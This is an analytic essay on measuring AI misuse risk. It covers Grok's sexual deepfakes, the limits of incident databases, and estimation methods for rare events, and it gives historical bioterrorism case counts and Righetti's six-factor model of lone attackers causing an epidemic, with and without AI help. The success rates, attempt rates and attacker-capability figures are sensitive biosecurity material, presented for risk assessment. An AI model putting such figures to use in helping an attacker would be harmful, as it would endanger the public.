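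Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The episode runs against the usual expectation that closed models are safer, since a provider that sets few limits can enable more misuse in a week than many downloadable tools do in a year. Still, governments knew which company to pressure, and xAI could change the service for every user at once, neither of which is possible with a model that people run at home.

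The estimate for Grok also shows that a count of incidents is a poor measure of scale. In little more than an hour, Grok would have produced as many images as the IWF found to be AI-made in all of 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the IWF counts only realistic images of child sexual abuse, and most sexualised images of adults fall outside its work. AIID counts events, so a single entry can cover one image or many. Of the 148 entries it added between May and July 2026, 12 concerned fake sexual images, including one about a man accused of publishing hundreds of albums.

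### Why this misuse is so common

For fake sexual images, all three factors in the basic identity are high: the number of people able to make them, the attempt rate and the chance of success. The IWF reports that a single application can now do what used to take several tools and some technical knowledge, so almost anyone with a phone or computer can make them. Many attempts succeed because the offender doesn't have to break into anything, obtain materials or deceive a victim. Each offender can also make a large number, since another image takes almost no extra money or effort.

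The motives are also ordinary, such as sexual interest, spite, blackmail and showing off. Some offenders are children themselves. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a commentary for lawyers who represent young people, warns that children may increasingly commit such offences against other children. In at least two of AIID's 12 recent entries, school pupils reportedly made or posted images of classmates.

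The 1,000 specialists in the earlier example caused 0.1 incidents per year. Suppose instead that 10 million people can use an image tool, and that the same share, one in 1,000, misuse it each year. If every attempt succeeds and each offender makes 50 images, 10,000 offenders produce 500,000 images. The count is higher because 10,000 times as many people have the ability, the success rate is ten times as high, and each offender makes 50 images.

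A high rate of sexual deepfakes is therefore weak evidence about harms that require rare skills or materials. It does show that when a harmful act becomes easy and cheap, a small share of a very large population can cause a great many incidents.

### What the counts miss

Nobody counts an image that stays on its maker's computer, and victims often don't know that such an image exists. Databases built from news reports also miss much of the world. An article from the AI Incident Database reports that between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID, although they have almost a fifth of the world's people.

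Totals can also jump for administrative reasons. In the United States, online companies must report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so the number of reports depends on how hard companies look. Suppose 100 companies each file 500 AI-related reports one year, for a total of 50,000. The next year, one company scans its systems more thoroughly and files 400,500, while the other 99 file the same number as before. The total rises ninefold to 450,000. An "AI-related" report can also concern images that no AI made, such as old photographs of abuse that a company finds in data it collected to train a model. A more stable measure would list each company's figures separately and count AI-made images separately from images found in training data.

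New laws have similar effects. In the United Kingdom, making sexual deepfakes of adults and possessing AI models designed to create child abuse images were due to become offences on 29 June 2026. Police figures for a new offence start from zero, so they will rise in the first years even if people don't commit the acts more often.

### Estimating hidden cases from two lists

Ecologists and epidemiologists have a way to estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. It needs two lists that different people compiled separately:

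total ≈ list A × list B ÷ overlap

Suppose a hotline has recorded 300 cases in a year and the police have recorded 200, with 60 cases on both lists. The hotline recorded 60 of the 200 police cases, or 30%. If it also recorded 30% of the cases the police missed, its 300 cases are 30% of the total, and the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different cases, so 560 are on neither. Chance alone makes the estimate of the total uncertain by about 200 in either direction.

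The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two databases that use the same news stories break this condition. Suppose there are still 1,000 cases, but the press covers only 400 of them and both lists rely on its coverage. List A includes 300 of the 400 and list B includes 200. By chance alone, 150 cases would be on both.

| | Independent lists | Lists that use the same news |
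|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that could reach the lists | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cases on list A | 300 | 300 |
| Cases on list B | 200 | 200 |
| Cases on both | 60 | 150 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 400 |

The second estimate equals the number of cases in the news, so it leaves out the 600 that the press never covered. In practice it would probably be even lower, because the most prominent stories are the most likely to appear on both lists. Matching errors would raise the estimate. If an analyst recognised only half of the 150 shared cases, it would double to 800, which is closer to the truth, but only by luck.

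Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, so the two databases would make a poor pair for this purpose. Hotline and police records would be better, as long as the hotline doesn't pass its cases to the police. Surveys can avoid lists by asking a random sample of people whether anyone has made such images of them, but they miss victims who never found out.

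### Laws that require incident reports

A few laws now require companies to report AI incidents to a government. Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has to combine these reports or make them public, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

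California's SB 53 requires only a handful of leading AI developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The individual reports stay confidential, but from 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar companies and events, takes effect in January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents, and they didn't expect the existing and forthcoming laws to add much public data.

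None of these laws would produce a count of sexual deepfakes. A single fake image falls far below the thresholds in California and New York, and its maker is usually a private person whom the laws don't cover. The reports may be more useful for rare, severe events, where even a few cases would be informative.

California's rules for self-driving cars provide a better model for measuring incident rates because companies must also report how many miles their cars drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in AIID stayed about the same while the miles driven increased. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile fell, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. For AI models, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of users or requests.

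## Biological terrorism before AI

Unlike sexual deepfakes, which are too common for anyone to count them all, attacks with biological agents (germs or the toxins that living things produce) are rare. Estimators have only a few dozen cases, and none caused an epidemic, the worst outcome. Most estimates of how much AI could add to this danger start from that short record.

### Attacks and plots on record

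Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They found 33, or 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in that period. These attacks killed 9 people and injured 806, and 21 of them took place in the United States. However, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological events in the same database for the same years.

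A single attack probably accounts for over 90% of the injuries from biological terrorism. In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with bacteria that cause food poisoning. They wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

These details come from *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a collection of case histories last revised to cover cases through the end of 2000. Carus looked into 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century and could confirm 180, most of which were threats or hoaxes.

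| Confirmed cases, 1900–2000 | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 |

Only the Rajneeshees, of the five terrorist groups in the first row, verifiably made anyone ill. A Polish official claimed that resistance fighters had killed 200 Germans with biological agents during the Second World War, but nobody confirmed it. The Mau Mau independence movement in Kenya apparently poisoned cattle with a plant toxin. A British protest group dumped contaminated soil outside a government laboratory.

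The fifth group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to commit mass murder and had far more resources than the others. By one estimate that Righetti cites, it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and some of its members had training in microbiology. The cult tried to spread anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead.

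In autumn 2001, five people died after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If the FBI was right, one insider with the relevant skills did more harm with a biological agent than a cult that had much more money but had to learn those skills.

Another database, kept at the University of Maryland, also records plots that never became attacks. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and excludes states. Righetti counted 581 attempts in it to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Lone individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%). With so few cases, sampling error alone means their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

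Righetti's 263 "successful" cases are probably plots that got as far as an attempt, whether or not they hurt anyone. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, describes a slightly later version of the database with 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and calls 284 divided by 593 a success percentage. In the basic identity, success means causing the harm, so 21% would be far too high for that term.

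Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts in Binder's version involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which cannot spread from person to person.

### Zero epidemics in fifty years

No known terrorist attack has caused an epidemic. The Oregon outbreak was by far the largest, and it was local. To see what fifty years without such an epidemic implies about the risk, suppose that the chance of one is p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of fifty years without one is then (1 − p)^50.

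| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance of fifty quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |

If the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by terrorism had been 1 in 10, one would almost certainly have happened by now. But fifty years without one are about as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000, so the record gives little basis for choosing between those two.

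As in the earlier example of forty years without an event, the usual limit is the yearly chance at which such a quiet record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 50 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/50, or 6% (the exact answer is 5.8%). Statisticians call this the rule of three, because with no events in n years the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. A planner who used 6% as the expected rate would be treating the highest rate that the data comfortably allow as the most likely one.

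A best guess requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of p seemed before anyone looked at the record. The estimator multiplies the prior weight of each value by (1 − p)^50, the chance of the quiet years if that value were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100% and takes the average. For a convenient family of priors, this works out as

average = (events + a) / (years + a + b)

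where a and b describe the prior. They act like imaginary past years, a of them with an epidemic and b without.

Laplace's rule treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally plausible at the start, so a = 1 and b = 1. This gives (0 + 1)/(50 + 2) = 1/52, or about 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%, with a = ½ and b = ½. This gives 0.5/51, or about 1% a year. Its advantage is that the answer is the same whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale.

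The answers differ by a factor of two, although both use the same data and a prior meant to be neutral. With zero events, the numerator is just a, which the estimator chose rather than measured. If there had been ten epidemics in the fifty years, Laplace's rule would give 11/52 and the Jeffreys prior 10.5/51, both about 21%.

Neither prior believably describes what anyone thought about epidemics, since both put the average yearly chance at 50% before any data. Someone who started from 1 in 1,000, with a = 1 and b = 999, would end at 1 in 1,050 after fifty years without such an epidemic. The estimate should barely change because, as the table shows, fifty years without one is what one would expect at 1 in 1,000.

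The starting year also matters. A hundred quiet years would lower the upper bound to 3% and Laplace's estimate to 1%. But in 1970 nobody could build a virus from a published genetic sequence, so the early years are weak evidence about people who can. Counting only the last twenty years raises the bound to 14% and Laplace's estimate to 4.5%. Both figures rise because they use less evidence, even though nothing alarming has happened.

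The record therefore makes rates well above 6% a year unlikely, but it is consistent with almost any rate below 1%. To choose among the lower rates, forecasters need other evidence, such as attempt rates per million people or expert judgement.

### What the databases miss

Both databases rely on public sources, so they leave out plots that police stopped quietly or plotters abandoned. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a plant toxin. The United States has had about 8 public ricin incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intended to use it. They may be overestimating, and intending to use ricin is not the same as attempting to, but nobody without access to police files can check.

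Failed attacks missing from the record matter for a forecast of AI misuse, because the more people have been trying and failing in secret, the more harm a helpful model could do. Suppose one attack succeeds every thirty years. This could mean 0.3 attempts a year, of which one in nine succeeds, or 10 attempts a year, of which one in 300 does. Miscounting the attempts doesn't affect the forecast as long as nothing changes. But suppose an AI model raises every attacker's chance of success by five percentage points. That adds 0.015 successful attacks a year in the first case, or one every 67 years, and 0.5 a year in the second, or one every two years.

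Some plots go unnoticed because the plotters switch to another weapon. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons. Other bombers may have considered poison first without anyone finding out.

The Maryland database also leaves out most crimes without an ideological motive. Four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012 are missing for this reason. Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal cases, most of them from 2014 to 2023, and its 71 events caused at least 64 deaths. The team's records of individual offenders include 12 people whose plots each killed at least five victims, killing 203 in total. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Most of these crimes involved chemicals or toxins, so they are poor evidence about epidemics, but they are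 a reason not to estimate the attempt rate from terrorists alone.

More cases come to light in countries with open courts and an open press. The United States accounts for 21% of the events in the main database and 62% of those on the criminal list, and Binder attributes the second figure largely to accessible court records. China's government reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two more for the rest of the period from 1990 to 2024.

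Attacks also come in waves. Binder identifies three surges in CBRN attacks, caused by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Russia or Ukraine. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that individuals without ties to any group carried out half of them. One shocking attack could inspire several copycat attacks. However, the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

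Terrorism comes in waves, which weakens calculations based on zero past events because they assume that each year is an independent trial. If the same few groups and ideas dominate for a decade at a time, fifty years provide closer to five independent observations than fifty.

They also make trends an unreliable guide to the future. In Carus's collection, 19 of the 27 confirmed terrorist cases and 40 of the 56 criminal ones date from the 1990s. Carus saw growing interest and expected that some group would become capable of causing mass casualties. Some of the increase may have come from better records, because an earlier version of the collection had only three of its 12 terrorist cases from the 1990s. The number of ideologically motivated CBRN events has generally fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten, so a forecast that extended the 1990s trend would have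 been far too high.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the future will resemble the quiet years since 2017. Carus's cases and Aum's experience suggest that past attempts failed mostly because the work was hard. If a new technology makes the work easier, the low historical success rate is a poor guide to future success rates. The record is more useful for estimating how many people want to attempt such an attack, although that number may also change once success looks possible.

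### Very large attacks

Deaths from terrorism are heavy-tailed. On 11 September 2001, terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as in the next deadliest attack on record. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising that was, given all the other attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, with every kind of weapon, and proceeded as follows:

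1. They removed the September 11 attacks from the data, so that the event could not influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. They drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats.
3. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in the sample, and used it to calculate the chance that at least one attack in the period would be as deadly as September 11.
4. They repeated this many times with new samples and averaged the results.

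One curve that fits the data is a power law. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is about

(x / 10)^(−1.4)

so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. At 3,000 deaths the share is about 1 in 2,900. That sounds negligible, but in a record with 1,000 attacks of at least ten deaths it comes to 0.34 expected events, and by the formula for at least one event the probability is 29%.

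Clauset and Woodard estimate the chance of an attack on that scale over the whole period at 11 to 35%. Spread evenly over forty years, that is between 0.3% and 1.1% a year. The range is wide partly because the power law and two other curves fit the known attacks about equally well but diverge at sizes where there are hardly any data. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the curves because an average can look more precise than it is. They conclude that an attack on that scale was neither an outlier nor unlikely. They got similar results using only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have made roughly the same estimate before the attack happened. They also forecast that the chance over the next decade would be much the same as in the past.

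The journal printed the paper with critical comments. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), the critics questioned how best to model rare and extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow a single pattern. Mohler, in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), drew on research into self-exciting models, in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. If attacks cluster this way, thousands of them contain less information than the same number of independent events, and the range should be wider than 11 to 35%. Another comment under the same title objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard concede that treating all the world's terrorism as one process is unusual. But the pattern has held through forty years of changes in groups and weapons, which is a good reason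 to take the estimate seriously as an order of magnitude.

Applying the same idea to biological attacks is much riskier. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used a power law from earlier research on biological and chemical terrorism, in which an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. They assumed one attack a year and extended the curve to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, which gave a 0.0014% chance of such an attack each year. They call the method naive and the result a rough first guess.

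The curve doesn't fit the biological record. It implies that one attack in ten kills at least 100 people, so at one attack a year, there should have been about five such attacks in fifty years. There have been none, which would have a chance of under 1% if the curve were right. This is probably because the curve assumes that every attack kills at least one person, while most of the incidents counted to get the figure of one a year killed nobody, and some were hoaxes. The curve is also extrapolated from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that would kill billions. These attacks differ in kind, because a pandemic virus spreads from person to person and anthrax doesn't.

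How quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier determines whether small or large attacks account for most of the expected deaths. By Clauset and Woodard's figure, attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare, so each larger size class adds fewer expected deaths than the one below it. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, they are three times as rare, so each larger class adds about three times as many. Nearly all the expected harm would then come from attacks of a size that has never occurred, so it can't be measured from any database of past attacks.

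### The 2006 risk assessment

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried another way to quantify the risk of bioterrorism. Its 2006 assessment used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into stages and gives each stage a probability. The tree began with how often terrorists would start an attack, covered their choice of target and agent, production, release and detection, and ended with the number of people who would die after treatment. DHS used the results to rank biological agents by risk.

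An invented branch shows the arithmetic. Suppose that terrorists start one attack every ten years, that 20% of them choose a particular agent, that 30% of those manage to produce it, and that half of those manage to release it:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003 attacks per year

If each such attack kills 1,000 people on average, the branch contributes 3 expected deaths a year. Adding up all the branches for one agent gives that agent's risk. But if the true value of each of the four inputs is twice as high, the branch contributes 48 expected deaths a year instead of 3, and a real tree has many more stages across which such errors can multiply.

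DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reports mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also finds the probability models needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. Its most basic objection is that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorists, whose planned choices are not random events like the failure of a valve.

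DHS disputed much of this. It attached to its reply a May 2008 letter contesting the advice to discard the 2006 assessment. In the reply, DHS staff complained that the main recommendations had hardly changed since the committee's interim report, and that some of them went well beyond a review of methods. In public, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its later assessments, produced every two years, which left the department to decide which recommendations qualified.

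### Attackers who adapt

The argument over method continued after the review. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues defended a similar formula, in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of an earthquake or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that there is a difference, because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can read risk assessments and do research.

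Their simplest example has five possible attacks, which a government ranks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, expecting the government to be ready for them. The bottom two look too hard, so the attacker picks the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker has seen it, no matter how skilled the experts who made it were. If the attacker instead always picked the government's top choice, that choice would be correct even if the ranking were random.

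Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In a second example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and both sides know this. Without a defence, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either plan's toll to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the attacker chooses plan B because it is more likely to work, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

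Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which works 30% of the time. The table shows the expected number of deaths in each case.

| Defence | Attacker can't test plan B | Attacker can test plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
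| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence against an attacker who can't test B is only the second-best against one who can. The probability that the attacker chooses plan A is either 0 or 40%, depending on research that the defender may know nothing about. Brown and Cox therefore advise defenders to list the possible probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In this example, that option is a light defence against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker can't test anything, however, it does worse than a heavy defence against B.

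More information can sometimes make an attack less likely. If the attacker can test both plans, there is a 28% chance that they will learn neither will work and give up. Brown and Cox suggest that governments could sometimes deter attacks by showing convincingly that they have good defences.

Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that the 2010 article already acknowledged. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that the reply had not refuted any of their technical points. Ezell had proposed that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when judging probabilities. Brown and Cox thought this could be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

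Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about where to put defences. Their objection is weaker against forecasts of the total number of attacks, because the historical rate already includes attackers who did research and changed their plans. It is strong again against estimates of how much a safeguard will reduce that total. Halving the probability of one stage in an event tree assumes that the people the safeguard stops will give up, but some of them will look for another way, as banned users of AI services often do.

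Numerical estimates of terrorism continued after the dispute, but it influenced the methods of careful estimators. Righetti takes from this literature the advice to keep models simple enough for readers to follow, explain in words the reasoning behind each number, and show how much experts disagree.

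## A model of lone attackers causing an epidemic

Righetti's own model follows this advice. It multiplies six factors to estimate how often lone attackers might cause an epidemic, first without help from AI and then with it. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, published the work to help decision-makers turn the result of an AI capability test into an estimate of yearly risk.

A lone attacker here means one person, or a group of up to five, who wants to cause harm and takes no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic means an outbreak that spreads from person to person and kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on its weapons, and the 2001 anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't spread between people.

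Righetti chose this scenario because an epidemic can kill far more people than most other attacks, and because lone attackers are among the least able today, so AI could make the most difference to them. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think the field is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist. Righetti agrees that state programmes and larger groups need their own analysis, and treats the results as closer to a lower limit on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

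### The six factors

The model is a longer version of the basic identity:

deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The first three factors give the number of people able to carry out the attack. Someone counts as able only if they would succeed both in the laboratory and outside it, so the only way their attack can still fail is if the virus doesn't spread.

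**Actors** are people with the money to try. Righetti sorts them into biologists with a PhD in laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. To estimate the number of biologists, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant American PhDs a year, then multiplies by 16 years (less than a full working life, because older skills go out of date), by the share with enough savings (60%), and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with other sources.

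**Laboratory success** is the share of a group who could reproduce a known virus in good conditions. Experts disagree widely about it. In an earlier assessment, 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75% chance. The share also depends on how soon people give up. Righetti assumes that each time the required effort doubles, half of those still trying drop out. Of the people who put in one month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI model that helped only after a year of work would therefore help few attackers.

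**Operational success** is the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory study and avoid being stopped. Righetti looked at other difficult crimes for comparison. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. The summary table labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but its figures are success rates. If the table's 67% for biologists were the share stopped, about 10,000 able biologists would remain, less than half the number in the detailed results.

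**The attempt rate** is the share of able people who, in a given year, put at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic. It is the least certain of the six factors.

**Escalation** is the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that any known virus within reach could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%.

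The estimate of **deaths per epidemic** comes from the record of natural epidemics. The average is 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Like deaths from terrorism, deaths from epidemics are heavy-tailed. In most of the sources Righetti compared, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers it to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

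### The baseline by group

The next table puts the first four factors together for a world without further help from AI.

| Group | Actors | Laboratory success | Able to carry out the attack | Attempts per million able people per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
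| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| All | 220 million | – | 171,000 | – | 0.0101 |

That is about a 1% chance of an attack each year. If an attack has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.2%, or one in 500. Biologists make up only 13% of the people able to carry out an attack but account for about 65% of the expected attacks, because their attempt rate is ten times that of science graduates.

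Righetti gives the operational success rate for the two less expert groups as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places, and the numbers of able people imply roughly 40%. This inconsistency has little effect on the yearly risk, which is 0.18% at the lowest of these rates and 0.22% at the highest.

The number of people able to carry out an attack is a bigger source of disagreement. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. They ranged from tens of thousands to under a hundred once expertise was taken into account. By Righetti's multiplier, a hundred Americans would correspond to about 350 people worldwide. Even if they made attempts at the biologists' rate, the yearly risk would be only 0.002%.

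### Why the medians don't match

Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws. The median result was 89,000 able people (90% range: 23,000 to 405,000) and a yearly risk of 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). The table lists 171,000 able people and a risk of 0.2% because some of these figures are medians and others are means.

Suppose two independent factors can each be 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability. Each has a median of 2, but the median of their product is 10 rather than 4, because the nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 100. Multiplying medians therefore doesn't in general give the median of the product, but multiplying the means of independent factors does give the mean of the product. Here each factor has a mean of 4.33, and the mean of the nine products is 4.33 × 4.33, or 18.8. This mean is well above the median because the product of 100 raises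 it a lot, while the median would still be 10 if that product were only 11.

Multiplying the medians of several factors gives the median of their product if the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, as is roughly true of most of Righetti's. But the model also adds the chances of an attack by three groups, and adding their medians doesn't give the median of the total. The three medians are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, while the figure for all attacks together is about 1%. The total is high whenever any one of the groups is dangerous, which is more likely than a particular group being dangerous.

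The numbers of able people in each group appear to be means. Righetti's ranges for science graduates imply that a mean of about 260,000 would succeed in the laboratory, with a median of 126,000, and the published figure of 250,000 is close to the mean. The total of 89,000 and the attempt rates are medians, so the 0.2% calculated from the table mixes means and medians.

The mean risk is higher still. For a bell curve on a multiplicative scale,

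mean = median × e^(s²/2)

where s is the natural logarithm of the upper end of the 90% range divided by the lower end, divided by 3.29. A range from 0.02% to 1.4% gives s = 1.29, and a median of 0.15% then corresponds to a mean of about 0.35%.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on a different AI catastrophe, argues that "means are misleading" when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude. A mean of 0.35% is misleading in that the true risk is more likely than not to be below half that. But someone betting on whether an epidemic will happen next year should use the mean. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 1.4%, the chance of an epidemic is the average of the two, 0.71%.

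The distinction between mean and median matters most for deaths. Righetti gives 2,000 "expected deaths" a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. An expected value is a mean, but 2,000 is the simulation's median. By the formula above, the mean would be about 8,000.

### Choosing an attempt rate

Few people are known to have tried to cause an epidemic, so Righetti looked at how often people commit or plan comparable acts. These rates differ by a factor of more than a million.

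| Comparison | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti used it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | Close to the true rate |
| Plots to kill an American president | 0.1 in the main text | Close to the true rate |
| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
| American mass shootings | 0.08 | At least ten times too high |
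| People with extreme beliefs who act on them | 0.00003 to 0.008 | Lower limit |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper limit |

The first row uses the Maryland database of plots, which has 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which an individual sought a biological agent other than a toxin. About half of those people seem to have had a degree. Dividing 6.5 cases by 21 million graduates and 30 years gives 0.01 per million graduates per year. A stricter count, limited to people who seemed, from their case histories, likely to have chosen an epidemic if they could, gives about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 0.002 per million.

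The estimate from beliefs starts with Americans whose beliefs could justify an epidemic, for example the belief that humanity should die out. There might be about 330,000 of them, of whom perhaps 27,000 would support violence. Judging by other extremist movements, between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those supporters act each year, and 10 to 50% of those who act might choose an epidemic. The median result is one American attempt every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million people per year. This leaves out anyone who acts without an ideology.

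For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters directly. Some answers were so high that Righetti suspects those respondents misread the question.

The figure for presidential assassinations seems to be mistaken. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. But an appendix lists 32 plots since the Second World War in a country with an average of about 175 million adults. That works out to one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, about a thirtieth of the rate in the main text.

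This could change the result considerably. The attempt rate chosen for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. The geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.0025 is 0.005, which is six times lower. If the rates for all three groups were six times lower, the median yearly risk would be 0.025% instead of 0.15%, near the bottom of the published range. The appendix ends with a rate of one in a billion per person per year, or 0.001 per million, which is 30 times lower than the rate chosen for science graduates. The model applies its rate only to people who would succeed. They may be more willing to try than the average graduate, but a thirtyfold difference is a strong assumption.

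There are also reasons to expect the rate to change. Most terrorists want attention or political concessions rather than as many deaths as possible, and a contagious virus could kill the people they claim to fight for. But lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, and some might choose a virus because nobody has used one before. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out.

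Better data would reduce the uncertainty in most of the other factors. Researchers can measure laboratory success by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, and can test practical obstacles with staged attempts, but they can't run a trial to find out how many people want to cause an epidemic. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that never became public, so Righetti thinks they could improve this estimate more than outsiders can. But even a complete list of past plots would be short, and researchers couldn't tell from it how many people would try once AI made success look likely.

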